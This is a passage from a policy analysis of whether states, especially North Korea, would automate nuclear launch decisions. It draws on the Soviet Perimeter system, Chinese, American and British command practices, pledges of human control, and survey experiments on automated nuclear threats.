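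Distrusting an accurate system can be as dangerous as trusting a flawed one too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. Horowitz expects people to trust many technologies too much at first, then too little, before their expectations match performance. When trust is too low, officers might ignore a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

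The benefits therefore depend on several conditions. The program has to be accurate, which is hard to establish when engineers must train it on simulated attacks. Officers need to know when it tends to fail and have a separate source of evidence to check it against. The leader also has to use the extra minutes to think, and he gains nothing if his forces use them to get ready to fire sooner. Horowitz considers a secure second strike the most important factor, because waiting is less risky for a leader who can still retaliate after an attack.

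North Korea meets few of these conditions. Its early warning is weak, and software cannot give faster warning of a missile that no radar has detected. Without a secure second strike, Kim may also be afraid to trust a program's recommendation to wait. Seoul and Washington would benefit if Pyongyang had fewer false alarms, but better radar would help North Korea track their aircraft in a war. Horowitz suggests that rivals could share methods that make AI safer without making weapons more effective, but admits it is unclear how this would work in practice.

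## Whether regime type matters: the records of Moscow, Beijing and the democracies

The short historical record does not clearly show that dictatorships are more willing than democracies to automate nuclear launch. As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closer to automated launch than any other state. But China, also a dictatorship, kept its warheads separate from its missiles for decades, and in the 1960s the United States, a democracy, had secret standing instructions for a "full nuclear response" if an attack killed the president.

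### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system on duty in January 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officers and designers who talked after the Cold War, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it. The journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson each drew on Yarynich for accounts published in 2009, and the two accounts agree on the main steps in Perimeter's operation.

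In peacetime the system was mostly dormant, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored light, radioactivity, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further explosions followed for perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour, it shut itself down, on the assumption that the commanders were alive. If the links were dead, it bypassed the normal chain of command and passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Thompson pointed out that this might be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

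The duty crew could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a heavy missile in Kazakhstan launched after receiving such an order.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of launch authority but not the decision to use it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise describes it as a system that automatically delegated that authority to a lower-level official. This makes Perimeter a dead hand, but not an automated launch system in the strict sense.

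The design also addressed a dictatorship's fear of its own officers. The crew had no authority to fire until the leadership had switched the system on, nuclear weapons had exploded and the links had gone dead. An officer who wanted to misuse Perimeter would have had to fake a nuclear attack. The sensors and link checks did more to make delegating to officers safer than to replace them.

### Why Moscow kept a crew

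Soviet designers proposed a version without a crew. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on it at a leading missile institute, told American interviewers in 1993 that the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Varfolomei Korobushin, a general in the missile forces. In Hoffman's account, the leadership was unwilling to leave such a decision to a machine alone.

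Korobushin said in 1992 that the system could launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. He may have been describing only the last stage, in which the command rockets fire the other missiles. Later, more detailed accounts, including Yarynich's, put a crew in the bunker. But all of these accounts depend on a few men's memories of a secret system.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer. A leader who saw a possible attack on the warning screens could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch on warning. This argument holds only if the leader trusts the system. It would also apply equally to a fully automatic version, so it doesn't explain why the generals wanted a crew.

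Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said it was working and that Russia had improved it. He worried, though, that an American first strike might leave few missiles for it to launch. Neither man said whether the improvements involved AI or whether a crew still makes the final decision. If Russia had removed the crew, outsiders might not be able to tell.

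### Poseidon

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone, is weaker evidence than it first seems that autocracies automate more. Vladimir Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested the drone by launching it from a submarine and running it on its own reactor. Schwartz and Horowitz count it among several exotic weapons that Russia is developing to get around missile defences, a motive that has little to do with distrust of officers. A human crew also still has to release the drone.

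The drone's autonomy matters mainly after launch. If it travelled at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 80 hours to reach a port 8,000 kilometres away, and the war might end in the meantime. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it lands within about half an hour. Radio signals hardly penetrate sea water, so Moscow might be unable to call the drone off. Russia could program it to come near the surface and listen for a cancellation, but that would make it easier to find. Whether Russia has done so is not publicly known.

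### China's one decision-maker

The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, holds authority over China's nuclear weapons. The constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, and The Washington Times (2024), reporting on a study of Chinese nuclear command, described Xi as holding the ultimate power over nuclear use. Wood, Stone and Corbett, whose research Saalman draws on, think an order would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

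For most of its nuclear history, China had almost every reason cited for automation. It had a small arsenal, poor early warning and two far stronger nuclear enemies, and Mao Zedong, a dictator who purged his own generals, ruled for its first twelve years as a nuclear power. Outsiders know of no Chinese dead hand from that time. China stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, with a central depot, Base 67, in the mountains of Shaanxi province. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later with whatever survived in its tunnels. The study that The Washington Times reported on also found several alternate national command centres, which suggest that China prepares for the loss of its leaders by duplicating headquarters.

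China's record is evidence against the view that fear and dictatorship are enough to produce automation. Chinese leaders probably did without it because they thought that even a small chance of losing a few cities would deter an attacker, so retaliation did not need to be quick or certain. A lack of technology is a less likely explanation. China had no warning satellites to connect to an automated system, but it could have built simple sensors for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Union did.

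A more recent test is Xi's treatment of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In 2023 he replaced its commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. If dictators automate when they stop trusting their officers, he should also have looked for ways to do without them. Outsiders have seen only a purge, as the opposing view predicts, but they would not be able to see a secret automation programme.

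### Faster retaliation

China is becoming somewhat less willing to wait before retaliating. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China was making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, a form of launch on warning. A Chinese white paper published a month earlier mentioned better early warning and rapid response, but the Arms Control Association noted that this fell short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

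A country cannot launch on warning if it first has to move warheads from a depot to its missiles. SIPRI has estimated since 2024 that China may keep a small number of warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. Mounting warheads in advance removes a physical obstacle to automating the launch of those missiles, even if nobody in Beijing wants a machine to make the decision.

The quicker posture also gives software more influence. Nuclear forces try to guard against false alarms by requiring that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, both report the same attack. An infrared satellite might mistake sunlight on clouds for a rocket flame, but a radar would not. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that China's emphasis on speed and its attempts to merge data from many sensors weaken this rule. If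 one program combines the two feeds before anyone has looked at them separately, an error in the program can look like agreement between the sensors.

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would help. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about each other's intentions, and that hardening missile silos could offset some of the dangers. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist whom Su and colleagues quote, worries that leaders would doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency, when they would have no time to check them. Su and colleagues add that the fear of missing a stealthy conventional strike could speed up automation.

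### What the Chinese army has tried to buy

Purchase requests are better evidence than speeches of what a military wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and then read a large share themselves.

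The army asked for AI in almost every part of conventional war. It requested programs that predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, or that help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". It also requested software to find submarines, track satellites, make and detect faked videos, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for command and targeting systems, but none of these concerns a decision to use nuclear weapons.

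That absence is weak evidence, because the collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons systems. Many of the notices were meant to attract commercial firms that had never worked for the army, and China would be very unlikely to advertise for nuclear launch software in such notices. Most of the projects were also small and short, often lasting three to six months, and the notices don't show whether any of them worked.

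The requests are more useful as evidence of what distrust of officers leads to. Probasco and colleagues think decision-support software particularly appeals to the Chinese military because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. This links an authoritarian army to AI, but the distrust concerns competence more than loyalty, and it leads to software that advises officers rather than replacing them. Such software could still matter in a nuclear crisis. If Beijing relies on a program to interpret world events, an American signal of restraint can reassure Xi only if the program identifies it correctly.

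### Washington's standing orders

American presidents also feared they would not live to give the order. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. From 1961 to 1990 the United States kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board who could take command of the nuclear forces if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed.

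The standing instructions for a president's death went further. According to documents the National Security Archive published in 2012, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968, after his advisers told him they were dangerous, to allow a limited response and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

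A democracy adopted these instructions and kept them secret from its voters for more than forty years. They resemble the "automatic" clause in North Korea's 2022 law in that people would carry out a decision made beforehand.

The United States even had most of the same components as Perimeter. In the 1960s it placed optical sensors near roughly a hundred cities and bases to report the flash of a nuclear explosion. It also kept its own command rockets ready in Missouri from 1967 to 1991. As far as anyone knows, it never connected these components so that sensor readings and lost communications would automatically release launch authority.

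In August 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give the order. They wrote that the United States might therefore need an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, to do all three. Other specialists publicly attacked the idea. That autumn Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, said he favoured using AI almost everywhere in the military but would hesitate to use it in nuclear command.

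Lowther and McGiffin worried about having too little time and about surviving a first strike, as Soviet planners had, and neither worry depends on living under a dictatorship. The difference was that their critics could answer them openly and without risk. An engineer in Pyongyang who suggested such a system would need to convince only one man, and a general who disagreed might keep quiet. But open debate protects a democracy only from plans that the public hears about, and Johnson's advisers had to correct the old instructions in secret.

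### The British letters

Britain has gone furthest in trusting people. Its missile submarines carry the prime minister's sealed letter and everything the crew needs to fire, and the officers do not need a code from London to unlock the weapons. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, a commander's checks before opening the safe that holds the letter include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

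Both the Soviet Perimeter system and the Royal Navy require signs that the government is gone before anyone acts in its place. Perimeter used sensors and a check of communications links to detect those signs, whereas the Royal Navy relies on a commander, who can wait another day and try another frequency.

| | Signs that the leadership is lost | Who decides on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Perimeter, 1985 | Sensors and a check of links | Duty crew in a bunker |
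| United States, before October 1968 | Officials judge that the president is dead or missing | The president, in advance |
| Britain | The submarine commander checks for signs of life | The prime minister, by letter, or the commander if the letter says so |
| China | Not public | Not public |
| North Korea, 2022 law | Command system "in danger", with no method given | Kim, in advance, if the clause means a prepared order |

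Britain can let its commander take his time because the submarine is hidden, but a North Korean officer beside a launcher that American aircraft are looking for cannot wait a day. This makes the effects of regime type and geography hard to separate, since the state that trusts its officers most also has one of the arsenals safest from attack.

### Are personalist dictators different?

Kim's North Korea is a personalist regime, in which one leader holds the decisive power and no party or army can overrule him. By contrast, a party leadership ran the Soviet Union when Perimeter went on duty, and three of its general secretaries died in less than three years without any change in the system.

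In 2014 Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons. They argued that these rulers fear for their own survival and see the bomb as protection, and that fewer people at home can stop them. Weeks had found earlier that personalist rulers start more international conflicts than leaders of civilian party regimes, which are about as cautious as democracies.

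This supports one premise of the case for automation, that a personalist ruler will sacrifice a lot for protection against foreign enemies, but it does not show that he will give up the launch decision. Most of the personalist rulers in such studies, including Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, never obtained a nuclear weapon, so they never had to choose a command system for one. A ruler who wants a bomb for his own safety may refuse an automatic trigger because he thinks it would put him in danger.

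Jacques Hymans (2012) argued that rulers of this kind tend to ruin their own nuclear programmes by bullying scientists and overriding professional judgement. North Korea, whose programme succeeded, is an exception. But nobody can fully test a system that could trigger nuclear war, so it depends even more than a bomb does on engineers who feel free to report faults.

### Regime type against arsenal, geography and fear

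There are too few cases for statistics, and the single Soviet example is weak evidence that regime type matters. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, Russia, China and North Korea, are clear autocracies, and one could add Pakistan, where the army controls the weapons. If one of the nine was bound to build something like Perimeter, and regime type made no difference to which one, the chance that the builder would be an autocracy would be 33%, or 44% with Pakistan included.

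Arsenal size does not explain the pattern either. The incentive argument implies that states with few weapons would automate first. But when Perimeter went on duty, the Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, while China had a few hundred warheads and no known equivalent system.

Fear for the leadership is a better explanation for Perimeter. Moscow ordered its development in 1974, when Soviet planners were evidently already worried about losing their command system, perhaps to missiles from submarines. That was five years before NATO decided to deploy American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany from late 1983 and could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in less than ten minutes. American planners also feared losing their command system, in their case to Soviet submarines near Washington. They responded by delegating launch authority, keeping generals airborne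 and building rockets that could transmit launch orders.

The Soviet Union moved towards faster or more automatic retaliation between 1960 and 1985, and China did so between 1980 and 2025, but both remained one-party states. Something other than regime type must have changed, most likely the accuracy of enemy missiles and the technology available at home. *Nukes and AI*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, also treats need as varying by country when it discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

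Regime type probably influences what a frightened state builds more than whether it builds anything. Washington and London gave authority to named people and relied on their judgement, while Moscow gave people authority only after a machine had confirmed the conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that outsiders may find claims of automation more believable from autocracies known to distrust their armies. That is plausible as a claim about what an enemy would believe, but in the known cases even governments that distrusted their armies kept a person at the last step.

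North Korea's geography is worse than Moscow's ever was and its fear of decapitation is greater, which makes some kind of dead hand likely. But the closest precedent, Moscow's system, unlocks authority for a trusted crew, and Moscow had far better sensors than North Korea does.

### Who has promised human control

Three democracies have made the clearest promises. The United States made its commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review. That summer it made the same promise jointly with Britain and France, in a paper for the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, however it uses AI.

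China's position has moved back and forth. In 2021 it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", and Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in 2024 applied the principle to nuclear use. Saalman points out that the white paper of November 2025 returned to the vaguer wording. This may be a deliberate retreat, or the drafters may have reused older wording. The agreement with Biden was informal in any case. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, told senators that the agreement was an important step but that diplomats still had to work out what it meant, according to The Morung Express' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks*.

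India took a clearer position in October 2026, when its representative told the UN's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. A year earlier, none of India, Russia, Israel and North Korea had a clear official position. The other three have since given no sign of a similar promise.

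On paper, then, democracies other than Israel have promised more than autocracies, but their votes at the United Nations show a different pattern. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies committing to this. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France and Israel voted against it alongside Russia and North Korea, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

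Their reasons differed, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. Washington, London and Paris objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run and disclose their systems. Opposing the resolution therefore did not mean supporting automated launch. Three of the states that voted against it had already promised what its first paragraph demands, at least for the launch decision itself.

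Two other votes that day did not follow regime type either. The United States, Israel, Russia and North Korea also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, and another on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that, on the general resolution, the American delegation objected to creating a global system of control over AI.

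The resolution on nuclear command put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is not binding. On 4 December 2026, a conference of the 75 states in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

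### What a promise can and cannot verify

A state could keep Perimeter and honestly promise human control, because a duty crew makes the last decision. Kim could make the same promise about a strike order he recorded in advance. He could even argue that a fully automatic system is under human control because a human switched it on. Su and colleagues note that some governments may mean a human "in the loop" and others a human "on the loop", who only supervises and can intervene. With a missile eight minutes away, a supervisor who must act to stop a launch is a much weaker safeguard than an officer who must act before a launch can happen.

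Most of these promises also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that agreement on this point draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they know. The joint American, British and French wording does cover actions that inform the decision, but none of the three countries has publicly explained how it would prove that a person had checked the information.

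Even a precise ban on automated launch would be very hard to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz think it might be impossible, because no government would show its enemies its launch system's source code and risk revealing a weakness. A single setting could determine whether a launch needs a crew's approval, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding agreement written into each state's own law, because cheating has worse consequences after a formal commitment. That would restrain a government with courts and a free press more than it would restrain Kim, whose parliament has never blocked anything he wanted.

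An agreement to keep warheads and missiles apart would be easier to verify than a promise about AI, because inspectors and satellites can check physical arrangements more easily than software. They can look for warheads in separate stores, crews at launch sites and vehicles that carry warheads to the missiles. These checks cannot prove that a person will make the launch decision, but a state that keeps its warheads in a depot cannot launch them automatically, whatever its software does. China stored its warheads separately for decades without a treaty, and North Korea probably still does in peacetime. But a ruler who fears losing his weapons in a first strike would find such an agreement much harder to accept than a promise about AI.

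## Whether an automated threat deters better

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear state has kept a person in charge of the final step in a nuclear launch. A ruler might still want to remove that person if doing so would make his enemies more afraid to attack him. It might, because carrying out a nuclear threat against an enemy that can retaliate is close to suicide, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would do it. If South Korean troops crossed the border and Kim Jong Un fired a nuclear missile at Seoul, South Korea and the United States would try to end his regime. The generals in Seoul know that Kim understands this, so they might doubt that he would fire. If he were already dead, they might doubt that his officers would obey his orders to launch.

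The economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* uses the national border as a rough dividing line between more and less credible threats. Nobody doubts that a state will fight for its own territory, but a government has to work to convince others that it would risk a terrible war over anything else. By this standard, Kim's threat to answer an invasion is fairly easy to believe, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a military exercise is not.

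### Binding oneself and leaving something to chance

If the other side believes a threat, it may not matter how much carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Schelling's example comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists carries explosives in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. He walks past the London police unharmed because they believe he would use it.

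Most governments cannot convince anyone that they are so reckless, but they can remove their own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy doesn't have to guess whether it will. Schelling argued that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the last chance to avoid it. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, provided the other driver sees it in time and hasn't done the same.

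Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, stake something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. Using a machine looks like the extreme case of irrevocable commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that delegating to officers or putting missiles on alert still leaves someone to decide whether to launch, whereas a computer fires when its conditions are met, whatever the consequences.

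Governments have also tried to get this effect without a machine. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, an American diplomat, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspected that the Soviet Union might not yet have had any missiles that could hit Washington. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. The "automatic" clause in North Korea's 2022 law may be closer to Norway's directive to its officers than to a computerised launch system.

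Schelling's other answer to the credibility problem was "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, two mountaineers are roped together and one wants something from the other. If he threatened to jump, the threat would be hard to believe because both would die. But if he moves towards the edge, they may fall by accident, and his partner may give in to make him move back. A state that puts its nuclear forces on alert in a crisis raises the risk of war in a similar way, without having to decide to start one.

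An automated launch system would bind the ruler to his threat and add a chance of a mistaken launch. Only the first reliably helps him, because an enemy who expects the system to launch if he attacks has a reason not to attack. He cannot prevent a mistaken launch by holding back. Even if an enemy of North Korea gave in, that danger would remain unless Kim then switched the system off.

### When an enemy would back down

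A simple condition shows how much a machine could change. Let V be the value to an enemy of going ahead with an attack, L the loss it would suffer from a nuclear strike, and p the chance, as the enemy sees it, that the attack would lead to one. The enemy should back down if

p × L > V

or, put differently, if p is greater than V/L.

Suppose the enemy values a successful attack a fifth as much as it fears a nuclear strike, so that V/L is 0.2. If it thinks officers would retaliate with probability p = 0.15, its expected loss is 15% of L and its gain is 20% of L, so it attacks. If a machine raises p to 0.27, the expected loss exceeds the gain and the enemy does not attack. But the machine makes no difference to an enemy whose V/L is 0.1, which would not have attacked anyway, or to one whose V/L is 0.4, which attacks in either case.

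For an attack on Kim, the ratio is probably much lower than 0.2. If the allies thought that losing Seoul would be fifty times as bad as removing Kim would be good, V/L would be 0.02, and a 2% chance of retaliation would deter them. Even if Kim's officers were frightened, the chance that they would retaliate is probably at least that high already. A machine would then help him only if the allies were almost certain that killing him would prevent all his weapons from being fired.

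The condition leaves out something Schelling insisted on, which is that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that he won't be shot for standing still. Let q be the perceived chance of a nuclear strike if the enemy holds back. Going ahead is then worth V − p × L and holding back is worth −q × L, so the enemy should back down if

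(p − q) × L > V

Suppose again that a machine raises p from 0.15 to 0.27, but that fear of a mistaken launch also raises q from 0.02 to 0.10. The difference between them grows only from 0.13 to 0.17, which is below 0.2, so the enemy still attacks.

The fuller condition also shows how deterrence can fail altogether. If the allies became convinced that Kim was about to launch anyway, q would be almost as high as p, and they would have little to lose by striking first. Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for pre-emptive strikes, is meant for this situation. An automated system that frightened Seoul without reassuring it that Kim would hold fire unless attacked could therefore make an attack on North Korea more likely.

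### Three experiments about Estonia

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical record of how enemies respond. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tried to address this lack of evidence with three survey experiments in Britain, published as *Delegating Destruction*.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

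The researchers varied whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision to carry out the threat. In the human version, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order to his armed forces. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if the country's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and the intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on.

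Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which corresponds to p. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake if NATO did not cross it, which is close to q. They rated their support for British strikes alongside NATO on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might allow a human to override it. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both of the milder versions from the second study, in random order.

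| Effect of automating the threat | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Support for striking | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| Second study, about 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| Third study, 117 MPs | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

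In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed striking, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human one. But support for striking was between 42% and 47% under both threats. Some supporters probably thought that Putin was bluffing, and others may have felt bound by the promise to Estonia.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought nuclear use about equally likely under the human threat (38.5% on average) and the automated one (39.1%), yet fewer of them supported striking when a machine would respond. That nine-point drop in support is about ten people in a group of 117, so the result depends on a small number of MPs.

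Under the simple condition, MPs should not have changed their minds if p had not changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the machine, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. The condition treats a firm estimate of 39% the same as one that is the midpoint between 9% and 69%, but a cautious politician may not. The researchers also suggest that an unprecedented machine would offer MPs a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

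The first study raises a similar puzzle. Automation raised the perceived chance of deliberate punishment by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived risk of a mistake by slightly more. On average, p − q did not grow, so the fuller condition gives the public no extra reason to hold back, yet people held back more. They may have assumed that Putin would switch the system off once NATO gave in, or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may have frightened them. *Out of the Loop* reports that belief in the threat accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to strike, so other explanations could account for the rest.

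Automating the threat also mattered less than making it explicit. All the participants had first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention using nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after that warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Among the MPs, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition to striking by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. A ruler could thus get about two-thirds of the combined effect by making his threat explicit, without giving up any control. Kim has already made explicit nuclear threats in his laws and speeches.

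In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects of automating a threat "meaningful but modest". Their case that automation can help a coercer seems reasonable, but the results do not show that it would help enough to outweigh the danger to the ruler who adopts it.

### From Putin's machine to Kim's

Participants in the experiments learned that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. This skipped the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing the adversary that the system is on. In a real crisis, analysts in Washington might have an intercepted conversation, a photograph of an uncrewed launcher and a speech by Kim, and disagree about all three. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such uncertainty could weaken the threat. They presented both threats in a strong form to compare them fairly.

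The choice of Russia also matters because it has a huge arsenal and once built Perimeter, so participants could easily imagine it building a similar system. North Korea has a far smaller arsenal and weak early warning, so an analyst might doubt that its system would detect an attack in time. But Kim has fewer ways to survive a war than Putin, which could make him look more willing to take the risk.

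Putin's threat was also part of an invasion. He wanted to keep what he had just taken, whereas Kim mainly wants to prevent an attack on himself. If Schelling is right about the border, enemies already find Kim's threat more believable than Putin's, so automating it would add less credibility. But Putin was alive in the scenario and could give the order. In North Korea, a machine would address doubts about whether anyone would fire after the ruler's death, which the experiments did not test. The 12.3-point rise could therefore be too high or too low for North Korea.

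The possibility of an override widens this difference. While Kim is alive, his enemies will suspect that he can turn the machine off and would do so before it launched the missiles. Schelling thought it very hard to stop an enemy from expecting "one more chance". If a strike has killed Kim and everyone else who knows how to stop the machine, no such chance remains. An automated threat is therefore most convincing as a deterrent to a decapitation strike and least convincing in disputes that Kim expects to survive.

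### Stopping an attack and forcing a concession

Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, which aims to make an enemy do something. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting. The threatened damage can far exceed the value of the field, because the mines never explode if the threat works. To compel an enemy, a state has to start something that will hurt unless the enemy acts, and it needs a deadline, a clear demand and a believable promise to stop afterwards.

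An automated threat is much better suited to deterring an attack than to forcing an adversary to act. Suppose Kim demanded that the allies cancel an exercise by Friday and set a computer to launch if they did not. The computer would have to recognise whether they had complied, and sensors that can detect an explosion cannot easily tell a cancelled exercise from a postponed one. If the allies asked for two more days, only a human could grant them, and if Kim could do so, the allies would know that the machine did not really control the launch. For the threat to work, they would also have to believe that he would not make another demand the following week.

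The history of nuclear coercion gives Kim little encouragement. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that demands backed by military force were no more likely to succeed if the state making them had nuclear weapons. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of their later book on the subject, reports 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states succeeded ten times, a rate of 20%, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Three of the ten successes came from one event, in which the United States, Britain and France each demanded that Serb forces withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

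One of the failed threats in the book was Kim's. In 2013 he threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions and the United States and South Korea cut back their military exercises, but neither happened.

The book's last chapter, *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, concludes that nuclear threats for offensive purposes "fundamentally lack credibility". Perkovich gives three reasons, and automation deals with only one of them. A machine would launch despite the terrible consequences of using a nuclear weapon, but a nuclear explosion would still not be a sensible way to seize an island or lift sanctions, and people would still usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

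Other scholars have questioned the statistics. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a collection of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley asked whether some findings depend on arbitrary choices about which state counts as the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States demanded a change, but the Soviet Union had created the situation by sending missiles to Cuba.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think that both sides in the debate neglect how states enter crises. A state that expects to lose will usually back down early, so the crises that do occur tend to be between well-matched opponents, and signals sent during the crisis determine the outcome. If a threat surprises the target, the target has had no chance to avoid the crisis, and the two states' nuclear strength should matter more. An earlier version of the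 article, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at about 30%.

If signals decide crises between well-matched opponents, an automated threat might help Kim slightly more than Sechser and Fuhrmann suggest, because switching on the system would be a dramatic signal. But he would gain little by surprising the United States, whose arsenal is far larger than his. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it is allied with the United States.

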